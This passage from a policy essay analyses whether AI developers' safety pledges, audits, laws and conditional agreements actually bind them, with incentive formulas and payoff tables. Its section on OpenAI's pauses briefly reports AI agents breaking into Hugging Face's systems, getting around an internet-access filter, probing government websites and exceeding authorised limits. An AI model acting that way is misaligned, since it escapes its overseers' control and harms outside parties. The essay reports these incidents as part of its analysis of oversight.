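where min means the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose that *g* is 300, *e* is 100 and *a* + *h* is 250. If the company couldn't revise its pledge, it would pause, since 350 exceeds 300. If it can revise the pledge at a cost of 120, the right-hand side is only 220, so it revises. Making the pledge sound more solemn might raise *a* and *h*, but it would do nothing for the company's reliability unless it also raised *r*.

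The penalty for revising a pledge probably depends on when the company does it. Karnofsky wanted to act before any threshold forced a decision, because he thought a last-minute change would send a much worse signal. If he is right, *r* rises as the pause gets closer, and a company that expects to want a way out should revise its pledge early. Anthropic's early revision was better for everyone than a silent breach later, as even some critics said. It also means that nobody saw whether Anthropic would have kept its original pledge when a pause was due.

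Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment the company won't follow, and they value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A release that broke the pledge would have attracted a great deal of public scrutiny and possibly regulators, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and defends the release will not. Williams and Freund had thought the old pledge had only a small chance of causing a pause, but their judgements are consistent only if it had some chance, because dropping a pledge that nobody would have followed can't make a dangerous release more likely.

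They also observe that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an automated system that could find jailbreaks as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it succeeded on 6 October. Anthropic kept this commitment, but it had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching. As with the school orchestras that may have switched to easier pieces, success alone doesn't show that publishing the goal made a difference. Karnofsky argues that people work harder towards a target within reach. That may be true, but this one goal can't confirm it.

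### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company had delayed training its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the initial stage, pretraining, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

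According to Scripps News, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, though it had kept updating its leading models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei presented this experiment as a small step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance, and he wants the law to require a longer wait.

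These measures took time and staff away from other work at Anthropic. Amodei argued that six weeks is a lot when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that it is nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were following them. However, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

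Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders can't check much of this. Only Anthropic's documents give the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blogger accepts that the company delayed something, because the prospectus it filed on 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Nothing similar supports the 14-day rule. The wait doesn't apply to safety research, Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and Amodei's essay names nobody who checks that the company complies.

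No pause pledge required the delay. If the old pledge had still been in force, Anthropic might have concluded that its safeguards fell short and waited longer than six weeks, or it might have felt the pressure that Karnofsky described, judged the next model safe enough and started in November. Karnofsky would probably say that the company found it easier to admit that its security needed work because it no longer risked having to stop for years.

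Anthropic still had some commitments at the time of the delay, though. Amodei had called on the industry to slow down in September, and he would have looked insincere if his own company had carried on at full speed. The Roadmap covers both security and alignment. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article that relays a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy by 19 November. The policy may therefore have had some influence even without the pledge.

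Critics were also putting pressure on Anthropic. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, that a coalition had declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day it listed its shares. Anthropic would have faced much of this pressure even without a pledge, so it belongs mostly in the existing incentive *e*.

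Amodei's essay also contains something close to a new pause pledge. He wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, adding in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has no threshold or test, and whether it applies depends on the company's own beliefs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to find out if it is wrong, or to stop if it does.

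### The market's response

Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, raising $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record. On the day of Amodei's essay, the shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45. If investors had welcomed the delay, the company would have gained more than it lost by waiting, *g* would have been negative, and a company that cared only about its share price would have needed no pledge to wait.

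The rise is poor evidence for that. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic at the end of that day, so funds that track its indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) links the coming addition to rises of about 11 per cent on the previous Friday and more than 3 per cent before the market opened on Monday. Investors who had read the October prospectus already knew about the delay. The price also swung from a low of about $74 on 25 November to a high of about $123 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). At most, the rise shows that any alarm about the delay didn't outweigh the other influences on the price.

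### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds called High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development. The Critical threshold works as a pause pledge because development has to wait if the safeguards aren't ready.

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it had paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI said it had also stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI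 wrote that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, reserving the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September OpenAI had said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release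 of a successor to Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI would probably have paused in September without any written policy. A company whose agents keep getting into places they shouldn't has to worry about lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and it can't easily fix the problem while those agents are running. The 7 August announcement is the best evidence that the framework had an effect. OpenAI restricted internal work on a model that it only suspected of reaching Critical, as one would expect under a rule about safeguards during development. But it did so less than three weeks after discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so it had an obvious reason to be careful even without the rule. The framework may have affected which work OpenAI stopped more than whether it stopped any.

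### Three readings of the same events

If only outside consequences make a pledge binding, a company would drop it once keeping it looked worse for the company than the public reaction to dropping it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 fits this prediction well. The November delay fits less neatly. The protests and the researchers' departures might have influenced Anthropic, but they would have been reasons for caution even if it had promised nothing.

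If giving one's word is itself a motive, a company's leaders should find a pledge hard to abandon and should keep it even when doing so is against their interests. Anthropic took a year to drop its pledge, and employees who talked about the mast seem to have taken it seriously. Yet the leaders dropped it before it had made them pause even once. Karnofsky, who led the change, hadn't been at Anthropic when it made the pledge, so like some of Vanberg's students he was dealing with a promise someone else had made. That can't be the whole explanation, because Amodei ran the company in both 2023 and 2026.

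One view is that cautious companies write strict policies but would be cautious without them, so commitments mostly reveal what their makers would do anyway. This is the simplest explanation for why Anthropic slowed down in November, nine months after dropping its pledge. But it also implies that Anthropic would have made its models just as hard to jailbreak without a policy, and the person best placed to judge says it wouldn't have.

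The record is too short to choose between these readings. Anthropic had a pause pledge for 29 months, and the pledge never led it to pause frontier training. It then delayed a model within nine months of dropping the pledge. The more likely explanation is that the models had become more dangerous and more people were watching, rather than that the pledge had prevented pauses. Comparing the two companies doesn't help much either, because OpenAI had both a written threshold and a series of alarming incidents, and nobody can tell how it would have reacted to the incidents alone.

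The pauses were also short, so *g* in the inequality was small compared with the gain from avoiding the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared. Under any of the three views, a cautious company might accept a delay of a few weeks. The three views lead to different predictions when a developer crosses its own threshold without an incident or much public attention, and would lose its lead by stopping. By early December 2026, neither company had publicly faced that choice.

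## Laws, audits and conditional pledges meant to bind AI developers

Anthropic could drop its pause pledge because nobody outside the company had to agree. Several laws and proposals now try to use governments, auditors and rival developers to make such pledges harder to drop or break. AI companies' earlier promises to a government, which carried no penalty if broken, suggest how much room there is for improvement.

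### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their models' weights. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

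Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each copied from the original text, and gave a company a point for each indicator it had met by the end of 2024, according to its own published documents. For example, they split the commitment on risks to society into four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

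A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, involved publishing anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. A company that does 80 per cent of what it promised and publishes evidence of two-thirds of that scores 53 per cent, the same as a company that does 53 per cent and publishes evidence of all of it. The scores could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, which might have contradicted what a company wrote about itself.

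The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. They estimate how many promised acts the signatories performed, but not how many they would have performed anyway. One of the searches for evidence went back to the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so a company could get credit for something it was already doing. Early signatories scored higher than late ones, as we would expect from selection. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they did anything differently because of it. That would help, but each company would have to estimate what it would have done without the commitment, and would have an interest in the answer.

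The commitments were also easy to keep if read narrowly. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company just behind the leaders could argue that the commitments didn't apply to it. The companies that joined in September signed a version covering any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

### Four things a rule can change

A company can compare breaking its pledge with revising it at a cost of *r*. If a breach comes out only with probability *p*, the company keeps the pledge when

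*g* ≤ *e* + min(*pa* + *h*, *r*)

A law or an agreement can raise the penalty *a*, raise *p* by letting someone check, or raise *r* by giving someone else a say in whether the company may withdraw. It can also remove the option of going ahead.

Changing only one of these may achieve nothing. Suppose that *g* is 300, *e* is 100, *a* is 400, *h* is zero and *r* is 150. If the chance of detection is 0.3, breaking the pledge costs the company 120, so the company breaks it. If auditors raise the chance to 0.8, breaking the pledge costs 320, so the company revises it for 150 instead. The auditors can get the company to pause only if *r* also rises to at least 200.

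### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company pledged to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that its controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord adds no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

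The outside auditor is the main improvement on 2023, because it should raise the chance that someone notices a failure. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who will probably want to be rehired the next year. The auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends, so a company with modest controls could pass every year.

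None of the four undertakings requires a company to stop training or withhold a model. If the auditor finds a problem, the board committee must make sure the company fixes it, but the company still decides whether to release the model. Six executives did put their names to the accord, a public promise made alongside the president, which may raise *h* for them personally and make a flagrant breach embarrassing.

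The accord could also weaken the incentives the companies already had. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) describes it as an attempt to avoid heavy regulation, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote that it should give people more confidence in the technology. If legislators relax because the companies have promised to behave, *e* falls. The signatories left room for a law, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops.

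### Evaluators who work inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees mostly what the company has prepared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators continuous access, like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it at once, without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI then made the same commitment.

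Embedded evaluators would be most useful for promises about work the public never sees. A team inside Anthropic, for example, could see when the company planned to begin training its next model and would notice if training started early.

So far, evaluators seem to have less access than a company's own employees. thezvi credits the companies for letting them in, but writes that they limit access because they have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. Any gap in access matters more if the company chooses what to withhold.

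Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those officials have legal powers, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic invited its evaluators, and a company about to break its word could send them away first. Their departure would at least alert people outside, so inviting them probably raises *r* a little. A law requiring the company to keep them would raise *r* much more.

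### Laws that penalise breaking one's own policy

California's SB 53, which came into force on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists topics the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company. If a company fails to follow its framework, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

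Under SB 53, a company can still release itself from its commitments by changing its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. The law therefore does more to raise *a* than to raise *r*.

The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and use another "for real". A kinder explanation is that any lawyer would advise against turning every aspiration into a legal duty. In either case, California can enforce only the compliance framework, which Anthropic wrote with enforcement in mind.

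Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists two similar state laws that Anthropic supported. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, passed in early 2026, goes further than California's SB 53 by requiring audits. SB 53 relies mainly on incident reports and protected whistleblowers to reveal breaches, so a compulsory audit should raise *p*. A company can't cancel a compulsory audit when the results start to look bad, as it could a voluntary one.

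The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this power. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that refuse.

A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion might lose a tenth of its revenue for as long as it delayed a new model. Each day of delay would cost it about $14 million, so even a certain fine of $1 million would not persuade it to wait a day. The largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. With an even chance of detection, the expected fine would be $750 million, which is more than the $580 million cost of a six-week delay but much less than the $1.25 billion cost of a three-month one.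 These figures leave out lost trust, which may be the most important effect of the Californian penalty, because an official finding would be harder for a company to dismiss than a journalist's interpretation of its policy.

Liability for harm adds another cost. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they have complied with every AI law, though he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation. Damages increase with the harm done, so legislators don't have to guess a company's profits to set them. But like Schelling's contractor without assets, a company that had helped cause a catastrophe couldn't pay the damages.

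### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding contract under which an AI developer would give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of the world's total output. The promise is cheap to make while such profits remain unlikely. If the chance of having to give away $100 billion is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $100 million.

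The clause could reduce the gain from racing, though it wasn't designed to penalise carelessness. Suppose that winning the race to build the most powerful AI is worth 1,000 to a company, and that cutting corners would raise its chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent. Cutting corners is then worth 200. If the company's reasons for caution are worth 180, it cuts corners. If it has promised away a fifth of the prize, cutting corners is worth only 160, so the company stays cautious. This works only on companies that want the money, and would have little effect on leaders who care mainly about getting there first.

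Payment would also fall due when the developer was best able to resist it. A company with profits on that scale might have more influence than the courts meant to make it pay, much as the Foole's usurper no longer has to fear other people's blame. The expected recipients would have a strong interest in collecting the money, but the company would have an equally strong interest in keeping it and far more to spend on lawyers.

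### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In June 2026, Amodei compared advanced AI to aircraft and proposed a law requiring qualified third parties to test every model above a certain size for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

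At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law covering frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks when they began training a new frontier model, when they began using one internally, and before they released it. Testing and embedded evaluators would be compulsory. A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the initial waiting period as 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, with an exception for safety work. The last principle would block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in its safeguards. An agency would set these thresholds, and Amodei suggested no values.

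This last rule resembles the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped, but an agency would hold the power of release, so the company couldn't free itself by revising the rule, and rivals would be bound too. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps, including a wait of only 14 days, as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He seems willing to accept tight limits, but only if his competitors are also bound by them. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that even one company can endanger the public by backing out of its voluntary commitments.

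Some critics distrust the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition rewards recklessness but asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that others fear tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards. A rule that suits Anthropic can still bind it, provided the agency could say no to the company in practice, even though most of the relevant expertise and evidence would be Anthropic's own. thezvi worries that requiring tests adds little unless failing one has consequences, because the major developers already test their models.

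Other critics find the proposals too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would leave companies fewer options than Amodei's thresholds, which would let a company go ahead once its safeguards had caught up.

By early December 2026 none of this was federal law. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November, but the new members had not yet taken their seats. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would require audits of AI systems that help to build new ones, and would override only state laws that were less strict. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Trump has warned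 that strict rules could slow the United States down, and has argued for milder ones by citing the risk that China will catch up.

### "I will if you will"

A company that fears its rivals can make its promise conditional on theirs. The effect depends on what the companies want. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. In each cell of the tables, the first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

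In the first case, each company gains by racing whatever the other does:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both slowed down.

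In the second case, each company prefers to slow down if the other does, perhaps because it fears an accident in its own laboratory more than it wants a lead:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this second case, A only needs to know what B is doing. If evaluators inside B confirm that it has slowed down, A gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by racing, so it slows down even without a penalty for racing. Doubt can keep both of them racing. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* to A and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*). A therefore slows down only if *q* is at least one half. If falling behind would be a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, A needs to be at least five-sixths sure.

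In the first case, the same information makes things worse, because once A has proof that B has slowed down, it can race and get 4. Verification helps only if something also makes A keep its side of the bargain. Suppose each company signs a contract to slow down if the other does, with a penalty of 2 for racing while the other has slowed. Racing against a company that has slowed then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 each gets if both slow down. If both race, each still gets 1, because the condition hasn't been met and neither owes the penalty. With the penalty, the first case becomes like the second, where proof is enough.

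The companies might manage without a contract if each can respond to the other. Suppose both have slowed down, A secretly starts to race, and B finds out after *n* months and races from then on. A gets 4 instead of 3 until B finds out, and 1 instead of 3 ever after. If A gives each month a weight of *d* compared with the one before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*dⁿ* ≥ 1/3

If *d* is 0.9, B has ten months to find out. If *d* is 0.7, perhaps because A thinks a short lead could decide the race permanently, B has only three months. The strongest argument for embedded evaluators is that they could shorten *n* to a few weeks.

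Conditional promises have another weakness. If two companies each promise to slow down if the other does, both keep their promises even if neither slows down. To avoid waiting for each other to start, they can agree on a date, or ask a third party to announce when everyone has signed and the obligations begin.

It isn't clear which table describes the actual companies. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), within about nine hours on 12 September 2026, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Leaders in either table would have reason to do this, because in both tables A does better if B slows down, whatever A itself plans to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing that otherwise their statements were "just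 another bid for regulatory capture". His challenge is a fair test of companies in the first table but not of those in the second, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down still loses by slowing down alone.

### Rivals who won't join

Karnofsky objects to a company pausing alone because some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. Such a rival has the preferences in the first table, even if everyone else has those in the second. A conditional pledge protects the others from being exploited, because they can go back to racing, but one company can then release them all by racing. If each company is 90 per cent likely to slow down, independently of the rest, the chance that all the others do so is 66 per cent with four others and 43 per cent with eight. In the second table, a company needs at least an even chance that all the others will slow down before it does so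 itself. Assuming that one racer is enough to end the pledge, a pledge that could work among five companies would therefore fail among nine.

A law solves this problem within one country. Amodei thinks companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination anyway, because these are legally difficult, presumably under competition law. But he accepts that democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as the American lead over China, because an unrestrained Chinese project would pull ahead if they lost more time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A country couldn't repeat a six-week delay very often, since each one would use up a quarter of a six-month lead.

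The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 2026 argued for international tools. To be useful here, they would have to let each government see whether the other's developers had slowed down, soon enough to respond. Between countries, nobody can easily impose the contract's penalty, so nearly everything depends on *n*. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei has welcomed. The channel might help them discuss an accident, but reporting incidents is much easier than proving that no secret training is going on.

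### The risk of being bound to the wrong act

All these arrangements make it harder for a company to go back on a commitment, which is good only if the commitment still makes sense. Amodei gives this as the reason Anthropic at first supported laws requiring only transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. A threshold based on the wrong ability can block a harmless model and allow a dangerous one. A rule that stops the most careful developer may also let a careless one take the lead.

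An escape clause reduces this risk but creates another, because a company may use it when it shouldn't. Suppose that developers reach a threshold 100 times. In 80 of these cases they ought to pause, and failing to do so causes harm of 10. In the other 20 pausing is a mistake, and it causes harm of 15. Three versions of the rule then compare as follows:

| | Wrongly paused | Wrongly continued | Total harm |
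|---|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | 20 | 0 | 300 |
| The company decides, and excuses itself in half of the 80 cases | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| An outside body decides, and is wrong one time in ten | 2 | 8 | 110 |

If the company wrongly excused itself in only 20 of the 80 cases, the total in the second row would be 200, and letting the company decide would be better than having no clause. The two options break even at 30 wrongly excused cases. The case for a strict rule therefore depends on both how good the rule is and how much one trusts the company, and people who distrust both will look for someone else to decide.

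An outside body also has faults. It may know less than the company, respond to lobbying, or favour companies that the government likes. In his June proposal, Amodei asked for safeguards against such political favouritism. If the body were wrong in four cases out of ten, the harm in the third row would rise to 440, which is worse than either alternative.

A conditional pledge is a promise with an escape clause tied to a rival's conduct, and the wording of that clause matters too. Anthropic's old policy released the company if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. That condition is reasonable, but Anthropic would have had to judge it from outside the rival. It would be much harder to abuse if evaluators inside the rival could confirm it. In the first table, the clause lets a company that slowed down while its rival raced move from 0 back to 1. But a company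 that could simply claim its rival was racing could also move from 3 to 4.

The proposed waiting period is short, which limits the damage from a mistake. If the wait turns out to be pointless, a company loses at most 90 days unless the agency extends it, and each extension requires a new decision. But developers could use the exception for safety work to avoid the wait. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, can make it both safer and more useful, and a developer in a hurry would have a strong incentive to call it safety work. Under a law, the evaluators rather than the company would probably have to decide what counts.
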